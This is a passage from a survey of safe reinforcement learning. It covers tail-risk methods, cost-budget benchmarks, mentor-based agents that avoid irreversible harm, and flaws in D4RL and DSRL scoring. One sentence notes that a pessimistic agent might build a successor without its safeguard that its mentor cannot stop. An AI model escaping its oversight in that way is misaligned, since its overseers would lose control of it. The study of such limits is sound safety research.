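If the predictions are normally distributed and value changes linearly with the next state, this lowers the value of an action in proportion to

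|K| · √( σ_E² + σ_A² )

Here σ_E is the spread between the networks' predictions, σ_A is the spread within each network's prediction, and K is how steeply the value changes from one next state to another. More data reduces only σ_E. MOPO's penalty does not account for how bad the possible next states are, and the factor K corrects this.

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems with random outcomes. In one, the agent must exchange 100 units of a currency before a deadline, and waiting for a better rate earns more on average but sometimes ends badly. In the other, the agent chooses doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies randomly. The comparison methods include CODAC, which learns a pessimistic estimate of the whole distribution of returns. They also include RAMBO and TD3+BC, which both maximize average return. RAMBO trains against an adversarial model, and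 TD3+BC partly imitates the data. Higher scores are better, and the "worst tenth" is static CVaR at α = 0.1.

| Method | Currency, average | Currency, worst tenth | HIV, average | HIV, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 78.8 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 53.9 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 99.7 | 31.4 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| CODAC | 74.0 | 67.6 | 59.9 | 26.7 |
| RAMBO | 99.6 | 28.7 | 73.3 | 52.5 |
| TD3+BC | 100.4 | 27.0 | 70.5 | 35.8 |

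In the currency problem, 1R2R's average return was about a fifth lower than RAMBO's, but its return in the worst tenth of outcomes was more than twice as high. There was no such tradeoff in the HIV problem, where RAMBO did almost as well as 1R2R in the worst tenth even though it doesn't optimize for those outcomes.

The results on simulated robots that receive random pushes were less consistent. On data from a learner's whole training history, 1R2R had the highest worst-tenth return or came within a point of it. On data that mixed a partly trained policy with an expert, it often did much worse than simpler methods. With strong pushes, its walker scored 10.8 in the worst tenth, against 60.2 for TD3+BC. Rigter and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that methods that use a learned model perform poorly on data from several distinct policies.

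These experiments provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. Rigter and colleagues chose α separately for each dataset by trying 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the simulator, so the adversary could at most double the probability of a bad transition at each step. Their networks also predict a single normal distribution, which they acknowledge doesn't suit environments where the next state falls into separate clusters. An action that almost always goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe has outcomes of this kind.

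### Combining tail risk with imitation

*RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) handles the two kinds of uncertainty separately. One part of its training loss makes the policy imitate the data, which guards against actions the data don't cover. The other part raises the CVaR, at α = 0.1, of the returns that a second network predicts. The policy is a generative model of the kind used for images, so it can represent several ways of acting in the same state.

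An ablation on data from a simulated walker shows why the method needs both imitation and CVaR. With imitation alone, the average return was 617 and the worst-tenth return was −96. Adding CVaR lowered the average to 586 but raised the worst-tenth return to 128. With CVaR alone, the average was −14 and the worst-tenth return was −53, and 63 percent of the policy's actions were unlike those in the data. Here, being cautious about bad luck did not make the policy cautious about missing data. In 1R2R it can, because the risk calculation includes disagreement between the networks.

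Fukazawa and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a departure from the data can change CVaR. For any score of actions that lies between m and M in a given state,

| CVaR_α(π) − CVaR_α(π_D) | ≤ (M − m)/α · TV(π, π_D)

where π_D is the policy that collected the data and TV is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities. If the score has a range of 1 and the policies differ by 0.01, CVaR at α = 0.1 can differ by up to 0.1. At α = 0.001 the bound is 10, which is no restriction at all. A designer who lowers α to account for rarer failures therefore has to keep the policy much closer to the data for the bound to be useful.

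In the main comparison, RAMAC had the highest average return and the highest worst-tenth return on all six robot datasets. In a second evaluation, which fixed the training checkpoint in advance and used longer episodes, the main version of RAMAC had the highest worst-tenth return on only two datasets. Another version of RAMAC was best on two more, and a method that maximizes average return was best on the other two.

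The penalties the paper calls rare are common compared with catastrophes. A hopper that leans too far loses 50 points with probability 0.1 at each step, so it has about a 65 percent chance of at least one penalty in ten such steps. In the paper's simplest example, one group of actions earns about 9 but loses 40 with probability 0.05, and another group reliably earns about 5. The first group has the higher average, at 7, but the second has the higher CVaR at 0.1. If the loss of 40 happened only once in a thousand times, the first group's CVaR would be about 8, and an agent maximizing CVaR would choose it.

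### What happens in the worst tenth of episodes

Most safe-learning algorithms limit average cost, and most evaluations report only the average. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but the cost in its worst tenth of episodes is four times the budget.

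They then measured this tail for five standard algorithms on three tasks in which a simulated robot must reach goals or press buttons among hazards. Every episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25. Each trained policy ran for 100 episodes, so the worst-tenth cost is the average over the ten episodes with the highest cost. This average ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The table shows six of the nine combinations tested.

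| Task | Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Worst-tenth cost | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

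Only CPO stayed within the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail, and it hardly did its task. The other algorithms exceeded the budget on average too, so the average alone would have shown that they were unsafe. The highest figure, 18.2, comes from a single training run.

Tetteh and Fleming next asked whether stricter constraints would bring the tail within budget. They tried four kinds:

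- Feasibility gating predicts the worst future violation, much as FISOR does, and maximizes reward only where it predicts that the agent can stay safe.
- Budget as state tells the agent how much of its budget is left, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is spent.
- A tail-driven multiplier sets the penalty on cost from the tail of the last ten training episodes instead of from the average. With only ten episodes, the worst tenth is one episode.
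- A quantile critic predicts the distribution of future cost for each action and penalizes its upper tail.

None of the constraints worked on the two tasks Tetteh and Fleming tested, PointGoal1 and PointButton1. As the constraints tightened on PointGoal1, return fell toward zero, while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where they tried two kinds of constraint, the worst-tenth cost was between 200 and 420. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing hazards also discourages the task. That would explain the lost return, but not why robots that had almost stopped earning reward still had such high costs. They trained each configuration only once.

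The results were very different for four walking and running robots, whose cost is the number of steps on which they exceed a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, combines a quantile critic with optimistic exploration. It kept the worst-tenth cost within budget in every run on three of the robots and in four of five runs on the fourth. On the half-cheetah, its return was 2,868 and its worst-tenth cost was zero. On four navigation tasks, it never kept the worst-tenth cost within budget.

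The running robots could also be trained successfully without optimizing the tail. A version of OQ-SAC that penalized average cost kept the tail within budget on both robots tested, and it earned more reward on the hopper. An ordinary Lagrangian method also kept the tail within budget, in single runs, when it trained with a limit of 5 or 10 instead of 25. If a robot can run well while obeying the speed limit almost all the time, pushing the average cost close to zero also removes the tail.

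Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. Every half-cheetah episode they examined was within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, some episodes within budget had a high return, but only 7 percent of episodes were within budget. Part of this explanation follows from arithmetic. If the ten episodes with the highest cost out of 100 average at most the budget of 25, at least 91 episodes must be within budget, so a controlled tail always comes with frequent safe episodes. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that these episodes also have a high return, so that is the informative part of the explanation.

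Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that their study can't separate this explanation from other differences between navigating and running. They tested it within one task by varying the number of hazards on PointGoal1, again with one run per setting. No setting met the limit. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while the worst-tenth cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With two hazards, 94 percent of episodes were within budget, but the worst-tenth cost was 116 and the return was slightly negative.

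Another method did much better on PointGoal1 by a different measure, the share of episodes that stay within the cost budget. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that keeps collecting new episodes and compares their costs with a reference distribution chosen by the designer. The reference specifies what share of episodes should have no cost, what share may exceed the budget, and how the costs of the rest should be spread. If the recent costs are close enough to the reference, the next update raises reward. Otherwise, it only lowers cost. Late in training, 98.7 percent of episodes were within the budget of 25, compared with 25.8 percent for CPO. The average return in those episodes was 9.77 for SteinGate and 19.21 for CPO.

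The two studies are hard to compare because Chemingui and colleagues trained for ten times as many steps. They also define the tail differently. RAMAC and the measure used by Tetteh and Fleming both account for how bad the worst episodes are, whereas SteinGate caps every cost at the budget, so an episode that costs 26 counts the same as one that costs 900. This suits a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, but when costs vary in severity, it doesn't show how far episodes go over budget. If the 1.3 percent of episodes over budget cost more than about 190 on average, the worst tenth would still average more than 25, even if all the other episodes cost nothing.

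## Agents designed to avoid irreversible harm

Penalties and cost limits need a designer who can list the harms in advance, and tail measures need a model that gives those harms some probability. None of these methods helps with a danger that nobody listed and no record shows. Plaut and colleagues reduce this case to what they call the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can learn which is which only by trying one, and then it can't go back. Without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result.

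Nobody can undo a real catastrophe by resetting the agent after an episode, so the main designs in this section let the agent ask a mentor. The agent can then learn from what this trusted person does without trying the action itself.

### A worst case over many possible worlds

Cohen and Hutter describe an idealized agent that starts with an infinite list of models of its world. Each model may depend on the entire history, so no situation ever has to recur and the rules of the world may change. The agent gives every model a prior weight, which is its initial probability of being true, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

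1. Rank the models by current weight and take them from the top until their weights add up to more than a chosen share β, such as 0.95.
2. Find the lowest expected return of each policy under any model in this set, and pick the policy for which it is highest. Call this number the pessimistic value.
3. Draw one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and compute the expected return of that mentor in that world. If it exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, let the mentor choose the action.
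4. Let the mentor choose as well if the pessimistic value is zero, the lowest possible since rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The third step takes the place of exploration. An agent this cautious would rarely discover by itself that an unfamiliar strategy works, but it can see the mentor use such a strategy. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected return eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They don't show how fast either happens.

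### Why the agent respects precedent

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the agent switching off a cooling pump. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a model that matches μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The proof runs as follows:

1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E predict exactly the same observations, so no data can favour one over the other. The ratio c of their weights never changes.
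2. The models outside the agent's set have a total weight below 1 − β. While μ_E has a weight above 1 − β, it must therefore be in the set.
3. Under μ_E, an action that causes E earns nothing from then on, so its worst case is zero.
4. If some other action has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, the mentor chooses.

The agent can therefore cause E for the first time only if the weight of μ_E drops to 1 − β or less. This can happen through bad luck, when the observations happen to fit false models better than the true one. Doob's inequality, a standard result about fair bets, limits the risk: the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. The weight of μ_E falls in step with it. So the probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

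1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior weight of μ, and c · w is the prior weight of μ_E. If μ_E starts with a weight of one in a million, 99 percent assurance requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻⁸. The agent's set then has to cover 99.999999 percent of its belief.

This assurance covers the agent's whole lifetime, so it is much stronger than the same figure for each decision. But a prior weight of one in a million is optimistic. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a prior that halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description, so a model with that weight has only about 20 bits to describe the world. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, since the resulting data could make w quite large, but those data can't raise c, for the reason given in the first step of the proof.

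A very high β also makes the agent less capable. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99 percent pessimistic agent would outperform many people, because people often overlook patterns that are 99 percent certain to be real. But with β at 0.99 and a prior weight of one in a million, the formula gives 1 − 10,000, so this agent has no safety guarantee. If β is high enough for the guarantee, the performance argument covers only patterns with less than one chance in a hundred million of being a coincidence.

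The theorem also requires the true world to be among the agent's models. These must include every model that a computer can run within some limit on time and memory, and checking for E must take little enough of both to keep μ_E within that limit. True rewards must stay above some positive number, or the agent might never stop asking the mentor. Even under these conditions, the computation is intractable for a large class of models.

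### What separates this agent from other pessimists

Like the robust policy that took the risky action in the two-action problem, this agent maximizes a worst-case expected return, but it considers a different set of models. An uncertainty set built around one estimated model can leave out a failure that nobody has seen. Cohen and Hutter's list includes a model μ_E for every event E that is simple enough to check, and data in which E has not occurred never count against that model.

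The agent avoids the event partly because μ_E gives zero, the lowest possible reward, after it. If μ_E instead gave a reward of 0.3 and every other action had a worst case of 0.2, the agent would cause the event. With a reward of zero, any action with a positive worst case is better than causing the event. When every action has a worst case of zero, an offline learner has to choose arbitrarily, but this agent lets someone who may know a safe action choose.

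The theorem limits the agent's actions, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting what happens. Suppose E is a failure in the two-action problem, repeated with γ = 0.99. Under μ_E, a failure ends all reward, but termination had the same effect in the section on penalties and did not deter the agent from the risky action. If E is instead taking the risky action for the first time, μ_E does deter the agent. But if the mentor takes the action once without harm, deterring the agent requires another model in which the second time is fatal, and then another for the third. These models become less probable as the count grows, so the protection weakens each time the action is taken without harm.

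The agent can also create a situation in which the mentor causes the event. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2, so the agent learns to favour heads. Let E be the event that an outside observer becomes 99 percent sure that the choices are biased. The mentor alone would probably never cause E, but Cohen and Hutter prove that E is certain to happen once the agent is involved. Combined with the precedent theorem, this means that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably build up the bias and leave the last flip to the mentor. The bias is harmless in this example, but a mentor who would never cause a disaster alone could similarly inherit a situation in which an ordinary action completes one. Ebtekar and Cohen note that more work is needed on whether mentors can stay safe after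 other policies have acted.

### A large imagined loss

Ebtekar and Cohen propose a simpler agent that averages over all its models instead of taking the worst case. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of −L, where L is very large. If the agent gives a probability q to receiving −L forever, its expected return, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, is at most

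(1 − q) − Lq = 1 − (L + 1)q

This reaches −1 when q is 2/(L + 1), and a mentor takes over at −1 or below. If L is a million, a suspicion of about two in a million is enough for a mentor to take over. The design works like a large penalty for failure, but nobody has to list the failures. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent keeps learning from them.

If L is at least 2^(K + C), the agent never causes an event before a mentor does. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event, and C is a constant whose value nobody has worked out. Each extra bit in K doubles the L required. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this one doesn't depend on how complex the world is.

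The theorem also shows that the protection weakens as an event recurs. The agent can cause the nth occurrence of an event only if n · (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds L/2^(K + C). If L is a thousand times the minimum, the event must already have happened 36 times. For an action that fails once in a thousand times, 36 harmless precedents are very little evidence of safety.

A larger L delays this, but it also allows more interruptions. A low value triggers the mentor at most L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w) times in expectation. If L is a million, γ is 0.99 and w is one in a million, this bound is about 1.4 billion. Because the bound is finite, these interruptions eventually become rare, but that could take a very long time. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent is impossible to compute exactly and that it avoids good new things as well as bad ones. It might also build a successor without the safeguard,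 and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

### Total risk and average loss

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid Bayesian models because of the computation they require. In their setup, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs over T steps, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Adding the payoffs would be misleading, because an agent certain to survive 999 steps and certain to cause a catastrophe on one would score 999 out of a possible 1,000, even though the product of its payoffs is 0.

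Regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and its expected total must approach zero as T grows. Ordinary sublinear regret only has to grow more slowly than T. Typical bounds grow roughly as √T, which permits about 1,000 units of loss over a million steps and about 10,000 over a hundred million. If each unit is a death, the longer run permits ten times as many deaths, even though the average loss per step falls from 0.001 to 0.0001.

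Requiring the total to go to zero matters more than replacing the sum with a product. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the agent's probability of catastrophe is at most the sum of its risks at each step, so driving this sum to zero also drives the probability of catastrophe to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove the same rate for the sum and product objectives.

### Why a mentor is not enough

An agent that asks at every step is as safe as its mentor but never becomes independent. So the number of questions should also be sublinear, so that the share of steps spent asking approaches zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that no algorithm can achieve this safely in general. In the worst case, any algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions has a regret that approaches 1, which means the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe even though its mentor never does.

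The proof divides the possible situations, here the numbers from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section, so asking about one section gives no information about the others.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong choice carries only a small risk of catastrophe, averaging 1 in 40,000 and peaking at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section. But the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so the expected number of catastrophes is about 11, and the chance of surviving all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

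### Learning from similar situations

The construction works because the mentor's choices follow no learnable pattern. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough for ordinary online learning. They also assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor would take action a′ in situation x′, then using a′ in another situation x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe, compared with the mentor's own choice in x, by at most

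L · (distance between x and x′)

Here L measures how quickly danger can change between situations, not the imagined loss above. The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step it draws a policy from the set and checks whether the mentor has chosen the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. If so, the agent usually acts. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random occasionally to keep improving the weights. The algorithm never needs to observe a payoff, which is realistic because nobody can observe the probability of a crash during an uneventful drive.

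The total risk stays small because learning limits how many mistakes the agent makes and similarity limits the harm from each one. In Plaut and colleagues' version, when situations are described by one number and T is a million, the number of mistakes is at most about 32 times a logarithmic factor, and each adds a risk of at most L/1000. As T grows, the number of mistakes rises more slowly than the risk per mistake falls, so the total risk approaches zero. Without local generalization, a single mistake could be fatal, so the agent would have to make none.

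The guarantee weakens quickly as describing a situation takes more numbers, or dimensions. The table shows the main factors in the bounds at a million steps, where n is the number of dimensions. The actual bounds multiply these factors by constants and, in part, by logarithms of T.

| Dimensions (n) | Risk factor, original theorem | Share of steps spent asking, original theorem | Both factors, later theorem |
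|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The original bound on risk is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T. With the constants set to 1, it falls to 1 percent after about 13 billion steps in one dimension and about 10⁹¹ steps in ten. These are worst-case limits, and an agent may do much better in practice. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their own rates are barely sublinear in high dimensions, and suggest that an initial offline dataset could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

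### Earning reward when errors are permanent

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish nothing else. Plaut and colleagues extend the approach to Markov decision processes with irreversible transitions, where the agent must also earn reward and never gets a reset. The mentor and the agent run separately from the same starting state, and regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret over T time steps is T − 1.

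Some earlier guarantees require only that the agent do as well as possible from whatever state it has reached. An agent in Hell meets this standard, since no action there does any better. Plaut and colleagues place Cohen and Hutter's performance result in this group, so the protection that Cohen and Hutter's agent has against permanent errors must come from the precedent theorem.

The extension uses the same algorithm. If its catastrophe regret, measured as a sum, is at most R, its reward regret is at most (T + 1)R, because R limits how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's. This drift lowers expected reward by at most about R at each of the T steps. As R approaches zero, so does the average loss of reward per step. The total loss may still grow, which is acceptable for ordinary reward as long as the risk of a permanent error vanishes.

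### Unsafe mentors and hidden dangers

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor follows the car ahead too closely, an agent that copies this has no regret but crashes as often as the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor is available. However, the mentor doesn't have to recognize danger in the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor with a veto may fail to notice that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the supervisor would never carry it out.

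Relying on a mentor also takes up the mentor's time. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents a practical algorithm that learns to detect and avoid irreversible states so that it needs less human help. In one example, a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. A person can put the object back, so this would not be a catastrophe in this report's sense. The problem is much easier if the agent can learn what is irreversible by getting stuck a few times.

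Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent with no mentor. It can follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, or abstain for a reward of 0. They prove that always acting on the first input, however unfamiliar it is, can make the expected loss infinite. If every input is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee even sublinear regret. Their own algorithm acts only where inputs are familiar enough, and achieves sublinear regret when inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution. Sublinear regret is the weaker standard, and the result also requires that abstaining be safe.

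The most doubtful assumption is that similar situations are similarly dangerous. In Plaut and colleagues' example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray normally carry about the same cancer risk. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a description based on size alone breaks the assumption. They reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent doesn't need the description, only a way to measure how far a new case is from earlier ones. But that measure has to reflect the jump, and whoever builds it may not know the jump exists. If the risk instead climbs steeply over the 0.1 mm, the assumption holds with a large L, and the bound on catastrophe grows in proportion.

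Dangers that the agent can't observe are worse. Suppose a human driver sees ice and slows down, but the car's sensors give the same readings as yesterday. The distance to yesterday's situation is zero, so the agent doesn't ask for help and drives at yesterday's speed. Plaut and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the agent observes everything relevant, and they list that assumption as a limitation.

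## How offline reinforcement learning is scored

Researchers judge mentor-based agents mainly by theorems about total risk, but offline learners mainly by scores in a simulator, most of which are averages. Many of the results in earlier sections come from the benchmark that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) introduced in *D4RL*. It pairs each fixed dataset, typically about a million recorded steps, with a simulator for testing the learned policy. Fu and colleagues chose simulators as a compromise, because tests on real systems are hard to standardize and methods that estimate a policy's return from old records were not yet reliable enough.

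### The D4RL score

The benchmark converts a policy's return into a normalized score:

score = 100 · (R − R_random) / (R_expert − R_random)

R is the policy's average return without discounting. R_random is the average return of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random, so that agent scores 0. R_expert is the return that scores 100, and how it is set depends on the domain. For the walking robots it is the average return of an agent trained by trial and error in the simulator, and for a simulated kitchen it is an estimate of the highest possible score. Policies for the walking robots can score above 100, as CQL did with 111 on one of the walker datasets.

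A published score usually averages over the test episodes of each trained policy and then over several training runs, called seeds, which differ only in their random numbers. Fu and colleagues used three seeds. Many papers also average over tasks. The formula is still in use. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), for example, also applies it to average returns.

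In one group of tasks, the average reward also gives the failure rate. A four-legged robot in a maze gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs 100 episodes of these tasks and counts the successes, so a score of 74 means 26 failures. The score does not distinguish a robot that flipped onto its back from one that ran out of time.

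Fu and colleagues also recommended choosing an algorithm's settings on some tasks, such as half-cheetah, and testing it on others, such as hopper, because trying many settings is impractical in the real world. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, noted that neither the CQL paper nor the paper on another leading method mentioned separating the tasks this way. If researchers choose settings on the test task, the final score leaves out the policies that failed during the search.

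### What a fall costs

According to *Hopper*, the Farama Foundation's documentation for the simulator, the one-legged robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for using its motors. The episode ends if its torso drops to a height of 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Falling carries no penalty, so the robot loses only the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps. Until version 5 of the simulator, a bug gave the robot its 1 even for the step on which it fell. The walker's rewards work in the same way.

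D4RL's expert hopper has an average return of 3,234, and a random one has about −20. If the expert earns its return evenly over the full 1,000 steps, very different policies can have the same score:

| Hopper's behavior | Score |
|---|---|
| Moves at the expert's speed and never falls | 100 |
| Falls at step 500 in one episode in a hundred | 99.5 |
| Never falls, but moves about 15 percent more slowly | 90 |
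| Falls at step 900 in every episode | 90 |
| Falls at step 500 in one episode in five | 90 |
| Falls almost at once in one episode in ten | 90 |

One fall in a hundred episodes lowers the score by half a point, a difference that variation between seeds can easily hide. A low score also doesn't imply falls. One of the hoppers trained on reversed rewards scored 31 without falling in any test, and a hopper that moved at the expert's speed but fell at about step 306 every time would score the same. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* plots episode lengths next to scores, so readers can distinguish these two cases.

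### A hundred test episodes of the risky policy

Suppose a benchmark tests both policies in the two-action problem for 100 episodes each and assigns failure a return of 0. The probability that the risky policy never fails is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. If it never fails, its average return is 1, compared with 0.8 for the safe policy. If it fails once, its average is 0.99. It falls behind the safe policy only if it fails in more than 20 episodes.

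The D4RL formula makes the safe policy look terrible. An agent that picks between the two actions at random has an expected return of 0.8995, and the policy with the highest expected return, which always takes the risk, has 0.999. With these as the reference points, always playing safe scores

100 · (0.8 − 0.8995) / (0.999 − 0.8995) = −100

The only policy that never causes a catastrophe therefore scores 100 points lower than random choice.

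Valuing failure at −1000 corrects the ranking in theory. The safe policy becomes the expert and scores 100, and the risky policy's true score is −100. But a test of 100 episodes has a 0.905 probability of containing no failure, in which case the risky policy scores about 150. With one failure, it scores about −2,350. Its score averages −100 over many tests, but a paper reports only one, and the risky policy will usually rank first in it.

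### Discarding the worst runs

A different problem with averages over training runs is that they usually include only a few runs, because training takes so much computation. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, report that 3 to 10 runs are typical, and that five runs on each of the 50 or more games in a standard Atari benchmark take over 1,000 days of GPU time. They ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew small subsets of the runs to see how much the published summaries depended on luck. Median scores varied so much that reliable comparisons would have needed about 50 to 100 runs.

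They recommend the interquartile mean instead. It pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Unlike an ordinary mean, it can't be dominated by one extraordinary result, and it varies less than the median from one set of runs to another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it as the primary measure because outliers can inflate the mean. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for learning curves as well, discarding the best and worst quarters of runs at each time step.

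Suppose six of eight training runs produce a policy that scores 90 and two produce a policy that scores 0. The ordinary mean is 67.5, but the interquartile mean is 90, the same as if all eight runs had succeeded. The interquartile mean shows how well the algorithm typically works, but someone who trains and deploys a single policy has a one in four chance of getting a useless one.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend using the interquartile mean together with performance profiles, which show the share of runs above each possible score. A profile of these runs would show that a quarter of them scored 0. Another of their measures, the optimality gap, is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target. With a target of 100, the gap is 32.5 for these eight runs and would be 10 if all of them had scored 90.

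But all these measures use one score per run, which is already an average over test episodes. If every run produces a policy that fails once in a thousand episodes, no run's score stands out, and a performance profile looks as good as it would if the policies never failed.

### Dispersion and tail risk

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measure dispersion and the worst results, which an average leaves out. They measure dispersion with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This range ignores both tails, so they add CVaR for the worst results. They apply both measures to changes over time within a training run, to differences between runs, and to differences between rollouts, which are repeated tests of one trained policy. In the example with eight runs, CVaR across runs at α = 0.25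 is 0 because the worst quarter consists of the two failed runs.

One study trained five algorithms 30 times each on several simulated robots, then tested every final policy in 30 rollouts of 1,000 steps. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training but did relatively poorly on both measures of reliability across rollouts. So an algorithm that performs well on average can still produce erratic policies.

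These measures can understate catastrophic failures. Chan and colleagues convert results to ranks before combining tasks, so an algorithm whose worst rollouts are slightly poor may rank only one place above one whose worst rollouts are disastrous. As explained earlier, a failure much rarer than α barely changes CVaR unless it greatly reduces the return.

Fujimoto and Gu used a simpler check, comparing the worst of ten test episodes with the average. The difference was usually small for a policy trained online with TD3, but surprisingly large for all the offline methods they tested. Randomness in the policy can't fully explain this, since their own method's policy is deterministic. The hopper simulator also varies only the starting position and speed, by at most 0.005. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that small differences lead the robot into states that the data don't cover.

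The worst of the last ten evaluations during training was also often much lower than the average, so a policy's quality can depend on when training stops. An online learner can go back to an earlier version or train for longer, but an offline learner has to deploy a policy without testing it first. Fujimoto and Gu therefore questioned whether offline learning is useful in safety-critical settings and whether researchers should report only the mean.

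Other researchers have adopted Chan and colleagues' measures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports dispersion across training runs and CVaR across rollouts of fixed policies. D4RL is of little use for studying bad luck because, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't cover random environments in depth.

### DSRL and its definition of safe

D4RL has no separate measure of safety. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with DSRL, the benchmark used in the comparison of FISOR and LexiSafe above. DSRL has 38 tasks, including 9 driving tasks, and more than 75,000 recorded episodes. To collect the episodes, Liu and colleagues trained safe-learning agents under a range of cost limits, then removed some of the episodes that had similar reward and cost.

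The reward score resembles D4RL's, but the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task replace those of the random and expert policies. The normalized cost is

(C + ε) / (κ + ε)

where C is the policy's total cost per episode, κ is the limit, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A policy counts as safe if its normalized cost is below 1.

This rule applies to each figure in the main results, which is an average over 20 test episodes, three seeds and three cost limits. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the limits as 20, 40 and 80 for one group of tasks and 10, 20 and 40 for the others. Suppose a method has an average cost of 30 whichever limit it trains with. Its normalized costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 under limits of 20, 40 and 80. These average 0.875, so the method counts as safe even though its cost exceeds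 the strictest limit by 50%.

Averages over tasks can also hide violations. A method that imitates only the safe episodes had an average normalized cost of 0.60 on the 15 SafetyGymnasium tasks in the main results, but its cost was above 1 on two of them.

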